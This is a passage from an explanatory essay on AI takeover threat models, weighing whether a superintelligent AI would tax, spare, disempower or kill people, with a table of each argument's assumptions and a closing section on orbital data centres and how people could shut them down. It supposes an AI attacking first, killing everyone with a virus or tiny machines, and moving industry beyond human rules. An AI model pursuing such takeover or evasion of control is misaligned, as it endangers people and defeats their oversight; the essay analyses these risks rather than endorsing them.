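Here d is how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. With S = 10, s = 1 and T = 4, the AI prefers to tax if d is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. By the same logic, it would limit its pollution to protect what people produce. He warns that training AI to care only about the short term could therefore backfire.

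The model assumes that the AI gains more each year from taxing people than it could after taking everything. Yudkowsky's example of horses shows how that assumption could fail. If machines could take over people's land and produce 5 a year there themselves, s would rise to 5. Taxing people would still bring in only 4, so the AI would gain more by taking everything, however patient it was.

People might also protect themselves through law. *AI rights for human safety* argues that, by default, people and AI systems would each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. It proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from peaceful trade. This could make war less likely, but it would also let machines legally buy the farmland that people depend on, so people would still need something like Korinek's human reservation.

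Attacking people could also create problems for an AI. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people would fight back and other AI systems would stop trusting the attacker, even though it could find the raw materials it wanted elsewhere. Another reader answered that a superintelligence might kill everyone with a virus or tiny machines before anyone could respond. The first reader expected that earlier technology would have improved human defences by then.

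In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would passively let industrial growth kill them, so he expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. On that view, a machine industry that slowly ruined the Earth would provoke a war, and machines that foresaw this might move into space early or attack first.

### What each argument has to assume

| Argument | What has to be true |
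|---|---|
| Machines will leave because space suits them better | They move before growth on the ground ruins the Earth, and have no further use for its land or sunlight |
| The solar system's size will not save people (Yudkowsky) | A dominant AI wants all the energy it can get and gives people no weight |
| Slight concern will save people (Greenblatt) | The AI wants people to live in a way they would accept, and can afford a short delay |
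| A patient AI will tax people and let them live (Thompson) | People produce more for the AI than it could get by replacing them |
| A fight would cost too much | People can still do serious damage, or other AI systems would punish the attacker |

The argument that space suits machines better than the Earth does is not enough without one of the other arguments. If energy were easy to get in orbit, machines would give up less by sparing the Earth, but they would still need a reason to spare it.

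### Satellites that people own

Today's orbital computing projects belong to companies whose owners, workers and customers live on the Earth. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) quotes the FCC as saying that SpaceX's satellites would process data "to be used back here on Earth". The satellites would reduce pressure on farmland and rivers only if they replaced data centres on the ground, and companies might build both if demand for AI kept growing.

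Governments could make the separation more complete by limiting industry on the ground while allowing it to grow in orbit. People would then rely on their own laws rather than on assumptions about what a superintelligence wanted. But enforcement could be harder far from the Earth. A scenario published by Elon University describes companies moving robot factories to the asteroid belt, where no rules on pollution or safety apply. In the scenario, the parent companies still control the factories, although the robots can build copies of themselves.

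For now, people could shut down orbital data centres by ending the supply of new satellites, since most of those in orbit would fail within a decade. A space industry that could mine asteroids and make its own chips would not need factories on Earth, so closing them would not stop it.
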